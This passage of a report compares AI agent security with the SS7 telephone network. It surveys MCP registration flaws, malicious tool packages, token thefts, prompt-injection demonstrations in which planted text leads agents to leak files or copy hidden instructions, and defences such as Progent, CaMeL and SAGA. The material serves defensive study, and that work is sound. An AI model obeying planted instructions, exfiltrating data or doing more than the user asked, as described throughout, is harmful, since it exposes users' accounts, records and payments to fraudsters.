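Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and allowed this automatic registration, and found a flaw in how 115 of them (96.6 per cent) handled it. Nearly all of the 115 let an anonymous stranger register a program and choose any address for receiving users' approvals.

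An attacker could use this to register a program and trick the bookkeeper into approving it on the server's genuine sign-in page. The attacker would receive the proof of her approval and could then act in her name. If the server was connected to her mailbox or cloud storage, the attacker might get into those too. She would have little chance of noticing, because 72 of the 119 servers did not show users where their approval was going.

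In this attack, the bookkeeper signs in with her own password and the server correctly verifies her identity, but it does not verify who runs the program she has just given access.

The 96.6 per cent figure covers only the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. From these, they removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 that strict company controls kept them out of. The excluded servers were probably better protected on average than those tested. The result therefore shows that the flaw is almost universal among servers that a stranger can easily register with, but not how common it is among all MCP servers or all those using OAuth.

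All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 in total. Their reports to developers led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They tested with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's, so the study is a demonstration and provides no evidence on whether criminals have used the same flaws.

Padilla also tested 414 servers and found 68 flaws worth reporting, of which he had published 19. One let an outsider pull extra records out of a document database, and its developer has since fixed it. He worked alone and checked the findings himself, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the published reports are specific enough for developers to confirm or dispute.

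### Trusted software that turned on its users

Postmark sends email for other businesses' software. In 2025 someone published an unofficial package that let AI agents send messages through a Postmark account. The first 15 versions worked as promised, but the next one secretly copied every outgoing message to an outsider's address. The security company Koi revealed the copying that September.

If the building firm had installed the package, none of the checks in the invoice example would have helped. The bookkeeper would have asked for an email, the agent would have called the right tool, and Postmark would have received a valid key. Reading the code before installing it would not have helped either, because the code was clean then, so the firm would have had to inspect every update.

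It is unclear how many people had messages stolen this way. Download counts give only a rough idea, since someone may download the package without sending mail through it. But this was a working attack on real users, so it is stronger evidence of danger than a count of open test servers.

Other malicious tools have turned up too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a study that found 47 MCP servers on public registries stealing credentials, running an attacker's code or quietly altering the results they returned. The survey doesn't report how many people had installed them.

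Automatic scanning catches only some tools of this kind. *After the Party* (2026) examined the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw between March and July 2026, when the registry nearly doubled in size. Tens of thousands of add-ons showed signs of being able to run commands and use the network. Many legitimate add-ons need both abilities, so a scanner cannot reject every add-on that has them. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 per cent of what they should have found, judged against a reference check.

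The theft of tokens from Drift did more damage than the Postmark package is known to have done. Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers on businesses' websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held access tokens for those accounts. In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens to copy data from the accounts. Google's threat intelligence group said more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Several technology companies, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, confirmed they had lost data.

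Salesforce had no obvious reason to refuse the requests, because they came with genuine tokens that its customers had granted to Drift. The intruders didn't need to deceive the chat agent, because they could use its stolen tokens to access the records directly. This makes any service that holds tokens for hundreds of companies an attractive target, whether or not it involves AI.

A well-defended company could have a similar problem. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT among the systems involved. *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) attributes the entry to flaws in the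 third-party software.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said some customers' contact and account details had been exposed, but Cathedral had not reached its source code, its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed accepted research standards. Abdullahi (2026) reports both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. According to the news-summary site AiSeek, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

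The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly, but they agree that outsiders got in and saw real data. That makes the case stronger evidence than a test on a volunteer. It is weaker evidence about the security of AI agents, because the intruders used their own agents and did not need to hijack one of Anthropic's. The case shows that a company's exposure depends partly on software it did not write, and that agents can now search that software for openings quickly.

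### How does this compare with the evidence for SS7?

| Case or study | What happened | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens, 2025 | Intruders copied many companies' customer records | Theft, confirmed by victims |
| Postmark package, 2025 | A tool copied its users' email to an outsider | A working theft, with an unknown number of victims |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Security researchers reached internal data | Real access, confirmed by Anthropic |
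| Open customer database found by Zhou and colleagues | Anyone could search more than 5,000 records | Real exposure, with no known theft |
| Decoy run by Hammouchi and Lenzini | Three addresses made 601 attempts to steal credentials | Attempts only |
| Registration flaws found by Zhou and colleagues | Researchers could register rogue programs on 114 servers | Demonstration |
| Flaws found by Padilla | One researcher reported 68 flaws | Demonstration |

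Only the first two cases involve criminals or other hostile outsiders taking something from real users, and neither depended on a server without a login. Researchers have counted such servers more thoroughly than any other kind of exposure, but more of the documented damage has come from other kinds.

Demonstrations of prompt injection also belong in the last group. According to Censys, Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that text planted in a public software project could lead an agent to reveal a user's private projects. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar demonstration by Snyk Labs, in which a web page made an agent read a file on the user's computer and send it to an outsider. Both demonstrations used real software but had no real victim.

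The evidence of harm is stronger for SS7, since it includes O2's confirmation of the German bank thefts and records of the Saudi operators' successful tracking. But SS7 had been in use for more than three decades before most of this became public, and MCP is only two years old.

Exposure, however, is easier to measure for MCP servers than for SS7. Nobody outside the telephone industry can scan the SS7 network to see which operators would answer an improper request, so ENISA and Ofcom had to rely heavily on what operators told them. A single researcher can survey MCP servers across the world in a few days and publish the result, and others can repeat the survey to check it.

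An internet scan can't show whether anyone has already abused an open server. A stranger who copies 5,000 customer records through a working tool leaves the records in place and the server running normally, so the owner would have to keep a log of tool calls and read it to discover the theft. Someone who put a server online for a weekend experiment is unlikely to do either. So the lack of reported thefts from open MCP servers is only slightly reassuring. American carriers' failure to detect SS7 tracking was only slightly reassuring for much the same reason.

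## Where does the comparison with SS7 hold, and where does it fail?

SS7 and AI agents are most alike in that, once they have accepted a sender, both can carry out a genuine command for someone who has no right to give it. They differ most in how commands travel. SS7 moved commands to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach, while an agent reads its instructions and outside content as a single stream of text.

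| Property | In SS7 | In AI agents | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being connected counts as being entitled | Exchanges obeyed any connected sender | Some MCP servers obey any caller | Close for those servers, but others check |
| Borrowed identity | Lessees sent messages under an operator's address | Thieves used tokens that customers had granted to Drift | Close |
| Legitimate commands put to harmful use | Text-delivery queries revealed where people were | A genuine payment request can pay a fraudster | Very close |
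| Intermediaries hide the source | Leases and transit carriers concealed the sender | The model mixes text from many sources | Close, for different reasons |
| Old versions survive | 4G and 5G phones still register with older networks | MCP keeps an older registration method as a fallback | Weak so far |
| Victims cannot see the abuse | A tracked phone works normally | Copied records stay in place, but a missing payment shows | Partial |

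### What the two systems share

MCP offers the check on senders that SS7 lacked, and the open servers in the surveys are ones whose owners left it out.

Local servers are closer to SS7. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes the command in a settings file to the computer's operating system without checking it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, which assumes that settings files are trustworthy and leaves the makers of host applications to protect them. SS7's designers similarly assumed that connected exchanges were trustworthy. Anthropic's assumption is easier to defend, since an intruder who can edit files on the bookkeeper's computer can probably do plenty of damage without MCP. But the assumption is already hard to change. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing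 local server from starting until its developer published a new description of it.

A stolen access token is much like a leased Global Title, because whoever holds it can act as someone else without appearing suspicious to the recipient. A stolen token is less dangerous, because its scopes limit the damage and the issuer can revoke it, whereas a Global Title worked with any network that would reply.

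The comparison holds best for the harmful use of legitimate commands. The telecoms news site Commsrisk points out that one of the surveillance actors in *Bad Connection* abused functions essential to roaming, so operators could not simply block those functions. The building firm can't block payments either. Agents add a difficulty of their own, because they can do harm without an attacker. Tran and colleagues note that an agent working as intended may still disclose private information in the wrong setting or do more than the user asked.

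Both systems also lose track of where a command came from. In SS7 this happened between companies, while with agents it can happen inside a single document. In July 2026 Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, described a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word, in which hidden instructions in one document could lead Copilot to copy them into the next document it helped to write. Whoever used the second document would have received the instructions from a colleague, with no sign that a stranger had written them.

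MCP's first authorisation rules, in March 2025, relied on the automatic registration method in which Zhou and colleagues later found many flaws. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback for existing software. Telephone operators keep SS7 for a similar reason, but they have decades of equipment and roaming agreements to support, compared with MCP's eight months of servers.

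The two cases differ more in their victims. Citizen Lab says covert tracking through telephone networks can go undetected for years. The building firm would hear from its timber merchant within weeks if a payment went astray. Unlike a Global Title lessor, the firm would also bear the loss, so it has a reason to take care. The firm's customers are worse off because they are unlikely to learn that a stranger has copied their details.

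### Schneier's argument about data and commands

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) used the telephone network to explain why prompt injection is so hard to stop. He began with tone fraud. AT&T could change its signalling tones or try to keep them secret, but callers would find new tricks as long as voices and commands shared a path. SS7 ended the problem by separating voices from commands.

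Schneier argued that language models have the same weakness, which he called the "commingling of data and commands". But he thought nobody could separate the two in a language model, because its usefulness depends on what it reads changing what it does. Developers could block individual attacks once they knew about them, but there would always be more. He allowed that a researcher might one day find a way to separate the data and command paths.

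Schneier simplified the history, since signals began leaving the voice channel before SS7 existed, and fraud was only a minor reason for the change. He also left out the later abuse of the new signalling network by companies connected to it. If someone built a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, agents would be in roughly the position of the telephone network in 1980.

### What researchers have learned since

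Research on how models work has mostly supported Schneier. When an agent reads an email, its software labels the text as coming from a tool, to distinguish it from the user's request and the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise each label's effect on a model's internal activity.

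They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifiers gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85 per cent as reasoning. The score was 83 per cent without any labels, and 85 per cent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model was using style to identify who had written the text, and an attacker can imitate style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2 per cent succeeded where confusion about who wrote the text was lowest, and 70 per cent where it was highest. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the work in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

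*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way, unless something enforces a separation. That exception is important because conventional computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and engineers have made them much safer by combining several partial protections.

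StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, separates instructions from data in a way that resembles SS7 quite closely. It puts them in separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instructions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires retraining, which may be difficult for a business that rents a closed model. StruQ also depends on the model to respect the separation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who tailored their text to StruQ succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time.

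*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests a sensible standard for success. A model should be able to use untrusted text for information without letting that text change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

Developers have made models much harder to trick. In August 2025, Schneier (2025) wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Later that year, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tests succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent with a hundred. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reports that in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per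 cent against the previous version. These tests differ, so the figures do not measure progress exactly, but the improvement is large.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against three Claude models using Anthropic's coding tool, and none succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test but had not seen the scenarios beforehand. Willison also describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of one man's email assistant, and all failed. He still would not use an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

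Prompt injection may therefore become rare but not impossible, which would still be better than Schneier's essay led readers to expect. But progress may not be smooth. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one.

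Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, so they use a conventional program outside the model to keep strangers' text away from the controls. The program checks each tool call and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule. This does more than SS7's separation did, because it also checks the command itself.

Two such systems have done well in tests. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of its tasks under attack, against 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and no attack of the kinds it covers got through. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1 per cent. But the developers tested these systems mainly on fixed sets of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues note that attackers who studied twelve earlier defences broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an attack designed with Progent in mind, and it succeeded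 only 2.6 per cent of the time. This was one handmade attack on a small model, so a determined attacker might do better.

Even a perfect separation would not fully protect the building firm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. In the invoice example, the agent might ignore the small print telling it to skip approval but still use the fraudster's account number.

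### The confused deputy

An agent that obeys the small print is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. Here the privilege is access to the firm's bank account. The SS7 operators that relayed their lessees' messages were confused deputies too.

Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. An agent has trouble doing this because, as Ye and colleagues found, the model does not reliably track who wrote what. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He advises developers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call,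 and to limit the damage.

So agents can have both of the telephone network's weaknesses at once. The model may take a command from someone who should only be supplying content, as old exchanges did when a caller whistled the right tone. Its tools may then carry out the command because it comes from a sender they recognise, as SS7 exchanges do.

Authenticating the tools solves only part of this. If suppliers can edit their own entries in the building firm's records, a fraudster could plant an instruction to the agent in one of them. The records server would prove its identity, encrypt its reply and return exactly what the entry contains. Every check would succeed, and the agent would receive hostile text from a server it has good reason to trust.

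The SS7 weakness can also appear without the older weakness of mixing commands with data. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. Willison first called it prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the agent never obeyed a hostile instruction. It took ordinary steps in an environment that an attacker had prepared. An agent that could perfectly distinguish commands from data might have done the same.

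### Where agents have the advantage

Agent developers started with protections that SS7's designers did not have. Remote MCP servers can use the web's standard encryption, and the protocol's authorisation rules build on a widely used system of access tokens. The surveys found that many owners do not use these protections properly, but an owner can start requiring tokens as long as its clients support them. The most important advantage may be that a firm can protect its own server even if others leave theirs exposed, which an early adopter of MAPsec could not do.

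Developers can also change agents quickly. In July 2026 a researcher showed that a website could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by removing one of the ways Claude could follow links. Microsoft had less success with the self-copying instructions in Word. After 144 days' notice before publication, it still had no fix that covered the whole class of attack, according to Willison. Its problem was harder to fix because Copilot's purpose is to read documents and write new ones, whereas Anthropic could remove a single feature.

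Frequent updates also make the risk harder to predict. Bucknall and colleagues observe that people's susceptibility to scams changes little, whereas the models behind agents change every few months. An update can remove a weakness or introduce one, so a firm that tested its agent in spring may know little about the version it uses in autumn.

Agents are easier to change than SS7 because they don't depend on telephone exchanges installed around the world. MCP servers are programs, so a developer can replace one without sending an engineer anywhere. But there are already tens of thousands of them, and some owners may never update theirs.

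Finally, a firm that distrusts a tool can disconnect it at once and do the work by hand, whereas the Kenyan network could not cut off a Portuguese operator without its own travellers losing service. A provider can also withdraw access for all its customers, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and later restored it. Those were models rather than tools, but the suspension disrupted customers who depended on them. Disconnecting therefore becomes more disruptive as firms rely more on agents, and it helps only if someone has noticed a problem.

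### Would another comparison be better?

Bucknall and colleagues compare agent protocols with those of the internet, which also began among people who trusted one another. The internet's basic protocols had no way to verify the stated source of a message, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. Like MCP, these protocols became more valuable as more people used them, which made later changes harder to coordinate. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Public money paid for the early internet over decades, while companies developed agent protocols in months.

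The internet is a better comparison than SS7 for the open servers and faulty logins in the surveys. MCP's remote connections use web technology, anyone can put a server online, and web developers have made the same mistakes before.

Internet routing is closer to SS7. Network operators tell one another which addresses they can reach, and for years other operators had no good way to check these claims. But a false routing message diverts traffic, whereas an SS7 message could request a particular person's location from a network. Tool calls are more like SS7 messages because they request a specific action affecting a specific person or account.

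Tool descriptions are probably best compared to the scripts that web pages load from other sites. Christodorescu and colleagues, who made this comparison, call it imperfect because a website's owner chooses which scripts to include, while an agent finds many of its instructions as it works.

The comparison with SS7 is most useful for problems that remain after a system has identified the sender. The Saudi operators really were the phones' home operators, and some lessees sent harmful requests through lessors that had agreed to carry their traffic. Web security has similar cases, but in SS7 they account for much of the recorded harm.

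A more basic objection, which is correct, is that no analogy can prove anything about agents. Only tests of MCP servers can show whether they are secure. Analogies can also do harm. David C warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely stopped those attacks by sending the database its commands and its data separately. People who expect a similar fix for prompt injection may build systems that are unsafe without one.

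Yet David C also uses the history of SQL injection to warn that a wave of breaches may follow if companies add language models to everything before dealing with the risk. SQL injection and prompt injection work differently, so knowing how to fix one helps little with fixing the other, but companies may respond to both in similar ways. The SS7 comparison, too, is more useful for understanding how people extend trust and neglect repairs than for understanding how language models fail.

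### Predictions that could turn out false

If the comparison is sound, most serious thefts involving agents over the next few years will use access that someone had authorised, such as genuine tokens and approved tools, rather than servers with no login. The Drift and Postmark cases fit this prediction, but there are only two of them, and both were known before it was made. A series of confirmed thefts from MCP servers with no login would count against the prediction.

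Companies will probably also begin to rent out agents' access to valuable tools, much as operators leased Global Titles. The tools' owners would then see a familiar customer's token without knowing who was using it. This might not happen if tokens identified both the customer and whoever was acting for it, and tool owners refused requests that lacked either name.

MCP's old registration method will probably remain common for years after its replacement. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhou and colleagues' survey in 2028. If nearly all servers had dropped the old method by then, their operators would have retired an old system, which telephone operators have not managed with SS7.

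If the comparison holds, outsiders will probably discover most of the abuse of agents, as security companies and journalists did with SS7. A security company exposed the Postmark package. But Anthropic reportedly noticed some of Cathedral's activity itself. If companies' own monitoring routinely caught intruders, agents would be easier to defend than telephone networks were.

The SS7 comparison's most informative prediction is that losses will fall more slowly than the success rates in prompt-injection tests, because fraudsters will still be able to supply false account numbers and misuse genuine permissions. If losses fall just as quickly, the mixing of data and commands was the main danger, and tone fraud was a better comparison than SS7.

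## Which protections answer the SS7 failure in AI agents?

Protections exist for most of what went wrong with SS7, but some are only research prototypes and none covers everything. Identity checks can keep out strangers and impostors but don't stop harmful requests from a genuine agent, so the building firm also needs rules that the model cannot change. Such rules have stopped nearly all attacks in tests, though some versions also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

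| What went wrong in SS7 | Protection for the building firm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges obeyed any connected sender | Each request names the agent, the person it acts for and the permitted action | A fraudster tricks the agent into making a permitted request |
| Lessees sent messages under an operator's address | Registered agents, with tokens that work for only one of them | An owner lends out a registered agent |
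| Genuine commands did harm | Fixed rules outside the model, and tracking of where data came from | Harm within the rules, and blocked work |
| Outsiders reached the control plane | Private consoles, and separate logins for granting and using permissions | An intruder takes over the administrator's login |

### Checking each request

When the firm's agent requests a £4,800 payment to the timber merchant, the payment server should check which agent sent the request, whom it acts for, and whether that person has allowed the payment. Checking only the agent's identity would be little better than a telephone exchange trusting a message because it came from a British address.

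An access token can carry all of this in a short record that the authorisation server writes and signs cryptographically, so the agent can present the record but cannot alter it. For this job, the token might name the firm's agent and the bookkeeper, and permit payments of up to £5,000 through one payment server until five o'clock.

As with MCP's own tokens, the limits on scope and recipient prevent a thief from using a stolen mail-reading token to access a bank account. The time limit makes a stolen token useless by the next day, whereas a leased Global Title worked for as long as the lease lasted.

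Expiry matters because ending a session may not cancel the token. Zheng and colleagues analysed a version of MCP that predates the July 2026 rules, and found that an agent's token could still work after the agent closed its session. That version of the specification only recommended limits on token lifetimes.

Tran and colleagues propose that each permission also state where the agent may send data, what type of data, and for what purpose. A server can easily check the destination but not the purpose, because it receives only the request. Global Title lessors had the same difficulty checking their lessees' purposes.

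### Registering agents

A limited token can still be stolen and used by someone else, as the Drift thefts showed. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system that ties each token to one registered agent. Suppose the timber merchant's agent wants to send invoices to the building firm's agent:

1. The firm's owner registers with a central service called the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that he is a real person. The merchant does the same.
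2. Each owner registers an agent. The owner creates the agent's cryptographic keys and signs its details, and the Provider checks and countersigns them.
3. The firm's owner gives the Provider a list of agents that may contact his, along with a stock of one-time keys. He might allow the merchant's agent ten of them.
4. The merchant's agent asks the Provider for permission to make contact. The Provider checks the list, hands over one key and the address of the firm's agent, and reduces the merchant's allowance to nine.
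5. The two agents check each other's certificates and compute a shared secret. The firm's agent uses the secret to encrypt a token that contains the merchant's agent's public key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
6. The merchant's agent attaches the token to every message. When the token runs out, the agent must return to the Provider for another key.

The shared secret comes from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard method. In its simplest form, the two agents agree on a number *g* and a large prime, and keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime. One agent has a secret number *x* and publishes *g*^*x*, and the other has a secret number *y* and publishes *g*^*y*. Each then raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret, which gives both of them *g*^(*xy*). An eavesdropper who has only the public numbers cannot feasibly work out this result.

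Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of hostile agent. SAGA blocked seven, including one that presented another agent's token and one that posed as a registered agent. The eighth had its own valid token, so it could send messages until the token expired or reached its limit.

The checks add little delay. With the two agents and the Provider in Asia, Europe and the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and about six minutes, which was at most 0.6 per cent of the total. The agents still completed their tasks. The delay depends mainly on how often an agent returns to the Provider. An agent that sends *m* messages, with each token covering *Q* of them, makes *m*/*Q* trips, rounded up, so a hundred messages at ten per token require ten trips. A larger *Q* saves time but lets a hijacked agent send more messages before the Provider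 checks it again.

For these results, Syros and colleagues make some large assumptions: the Provider follows the rules, nobody tampers with its registry, the agents' keys stay secret, and the identity service reliably recognises real people. A Provider that charged for each registration might have the same incentive as a Global Title lessor, because it would collect the fees while careless checks harmed other people.

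SAGA would not prevent leasing either. An owner could give another company his agent's keys and token, and that company could then act as the agent. Syros and colleagues rely on the token's limits to contain the harm, and on victims to block the agent once they notice.

Delegation records would at least make honest sharing of access visible. Syros and colleagues cite an earlier design by South and colleagues, in which users issue tokens that delegate authority to their agents. If every company in the chain of SS7 leases described earlier had needed to sign such a record in its own name, the Kenyan network would have seen the texting company and the number-checking firm behind the British address. It would still have seen the private investigator as a fraud consultant, because he registered as one.

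No party in a delegation chain should be able to pass on more authority than it received. According to Zheng and colleagues, A2A does not define this limit, and in their model a hostile agent could pass on a capability that the original grant did not include.

### SIM cards for agents

Mobile operators could vouch for agents' identities instead. *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025) proposes using the technology behind eSIMs, the programmable SIM chips built into phones. An operator would keep a SIM profile for each agent in secure hardware at its data centre. When the bank asked the building firm's agent to prove its identity, the agent would forward the bank's challenge to the operator. The operator would check that the agent was entitled to use the profile, and the hardware would sign the reply.

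The agent would never hold the secret key, whereas a SAGA agent stores its own. An intruder on the bookkeeper's computer therefore could not copy the key and use it elsewhere, though he could keep requesting signatures while he controlled the agent. Barros suggests limiting the rate of requests and requiring evidence that the agent is running in an approved environment.

Barros offers a concept, with no working system or measurements to compare with SAGA's. Current standards tie each eSIM to a physical chip and are designed for devices that have a radio and last for months or years, but an agent may run for a few seconds on a rented computer with no radio.

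SS7's history gives another reason for caution. When the Kenyan subscriber landed in Lisbon, her SIM card correctly proved that it was genuine. The weakness was in the messages operators sent one another about her. Barros counts "existing roaming and trust frameworks" among the advantages of his proposal, but those frameworks also let surveillance companies in. Operators' hardware would be more useful if the bank could verify each signature itself, without relying on one operator to vouch for another.

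Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey processors that can isolate a program even from the company that owns the computer, and can prove to an outsider which program is running. These processors could protect the building firm's tokens from a dishonest cloud provider. Forough and colleagues conclude that several of the components seem ready for targeted use, but that no established system yet protects everything an agent does. Even when the right program is proven to be running, a fraudster's email may have misled it.

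### Rules that the model cannot change

The Saudi operators' location requests would have passed any identity check, and so would a fraudulent payment request from the building firm's own agent. Such requests are hard for signalling firewalls to filter, partly because the firewalls cannot determine why a foreign network sent them. A firewall for an agent has an advantage because it can check requests against what the user asked the agent to do.

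With the method in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the bookkeeper's request into a list of tool calls permitted for that task, with limits on their inputs, before the agent reads any email. A conventional program then checks every call and blocks any that the list does not allow.

The agent may need different permissions as it learns more, so the language model can propose new rules after a tool returns its result. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the current rules already allow, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise they need approval. A program called a solver compares the two sets of allowed calls by logic alone, so the wording of an email cannot make an expansion pass as harmless.

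If the rules allowed payments only to accounts in the firm's records, paying the fraudster would require expanding them, and the firm could refuse. But the bookkeeper said only "deal with this morning's invoices". The model might interpret that as permission to pay any account, then read the fraudster's email and narrow the permission to his account alone. Progent would accept this change automatically, because the narrower rule allows nothing new.

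Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request can leave an agent with too much permission. Their system, Progent, addresses this by letting an organisation set fixed rules that override those written for a task. The building firm should use one to forbid payments to any account not on an approved list.

In Progent's main test, 1 per cent of attacks succeeded when the approver accepted every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, none succeeded. Keeping the initial rules unchanged still cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. In a second set of tests, 3.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tool closely resembled one that the task needed.

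Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against the newer Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. When Narisetty and colleagues tried Progent with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. Rules enforced outside the model therefore seem to help both strong and weak models, though weak ones remain more exposed.

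### Tracking where data came from

In the invoice example, the payment server could not tell whether the account number came from the firm's records or from an email. Some systems solve this by labelling every piece of data with its source and keeping the label on anything the agent derives from it. A rule could then require that every account number used in a payment come from the firm's records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the goal of this labelling as preventing untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions without authorisation.

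CaMeL combines these labels with a plan. It turns the user's request into a short program and runs it, so an email can supply a value the program needs but cannot add a step. FIDES labels data for both secrecy and trustworthiness and checks the labels before a sensitive action.

The protection depends on the labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabelled data as trusted. Text that the bookkeeper pastes into her own request also counts as hers, even if a fraudster wrote it. And if a fraudster changed the merchant's account number in the firm's records, the label would be correct but the payment would still go to the fraudster.

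Tracking can also stop an agent from finishing its work. CaMeL completed only slightly fewer tasks in its developers' tests, but *SPA* (2026) reports a much larger drop for a different system, which plans each task in advance. Adding data-flow controls to that system cut the attack success rate from 0.4 per cent to zero, but it also cut the task completion rate from 53 to 29 per cent. That seems too large a loss for so small a gain in security, although a fixed set of attacks may understate how much the controls would help against an attacker who had studied the system.

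Office work may be harder still. Most of these results come from the AgentDojo benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds. An agent can therefore score well by sticking to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it meets. At the building firm, such an agent would overpay if an honest merchant wrote that part of the order had been cancelled and asked it to check the credit note before paying.

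Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outsiders. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of them. Progent also did much worse, because accurate rules are hard to write when an agent has many tools. Li and colleagues concluded that almost all ten defences they tested were either insecure or too restrictive for real use.

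A firm choosing between products should also ask how they perform against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences, including Progent and CaMeL, by having a language model repeatedly rewrite each attack using feedback on that attack's best earlier versions.

Some attacks would remain even if the rules worked perfectly. A supplier might persuade the agent to choose its timber over a cheaper rival's, with the agent making only permitted tool calls. A hostile email might lead the agent to give the bookkeeper a false summary, which she then acts on herself. Shi and colleagues place both kinds of attack outside Progent's scope. When Progent runs as a separate gateway, it also cannot check tools built into the agent.

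### Protecting the controls

Someone who can edit the list of approved accounts doesn't need to trick the agent. The building firm should therefore keep its administration console off the public internet and let staff reach it only through a private network. The console should still require a login, because SS7 was also a private network and outsiders gained access to it.

The firm should also separate the power to grant permissions from the power to use them. The agent could pay accounts on the approved list, but only a director could add accounts to it, using a login that no agent holds. Even in a very small firm where the director is also the bookkeeper, separate logins would prevent a hijacked agent from approving the fraudster's account.

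Tran and colleagues propose a version of this for larger companies. Administrators would set the rules in a control plane that agents cannot reach, and a small program beside each agent would enforce them. The program could allow a request, block it, remove sensitive details or ask a person, and would record each decision. The design is untested, and Tran and colleagues warn that an attacker might manipulate the information the agent gives the program so that it approves a request it should refuse.

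Logs need to cover changes to the rules as well as individual tool calls. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the firm should be able to find out who added that account, when, and what the entry was before. The firm should keep a copy of the logs where neither the agent nor the administrator's login can erase it.

A company can restrict a faulty tool without other companies that use it learning of the fault. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a warning system for telephone networks in which one supplier's agents use another's tools. A supplier that found a fault would lower the tool's published trust status, and everyone relying on the tool would receive a notice. In simulations, this cut the time that a fault could spread unnoticed from hours to little more than the time needed to deliver the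 notice.

The simulations cannot show whether a supplier would promptly report a fault in its own product, or whether its customers would respond. Tracking from a Swedish address continued after Citizen Lab publicly warned about it.

### Gaps between protocols

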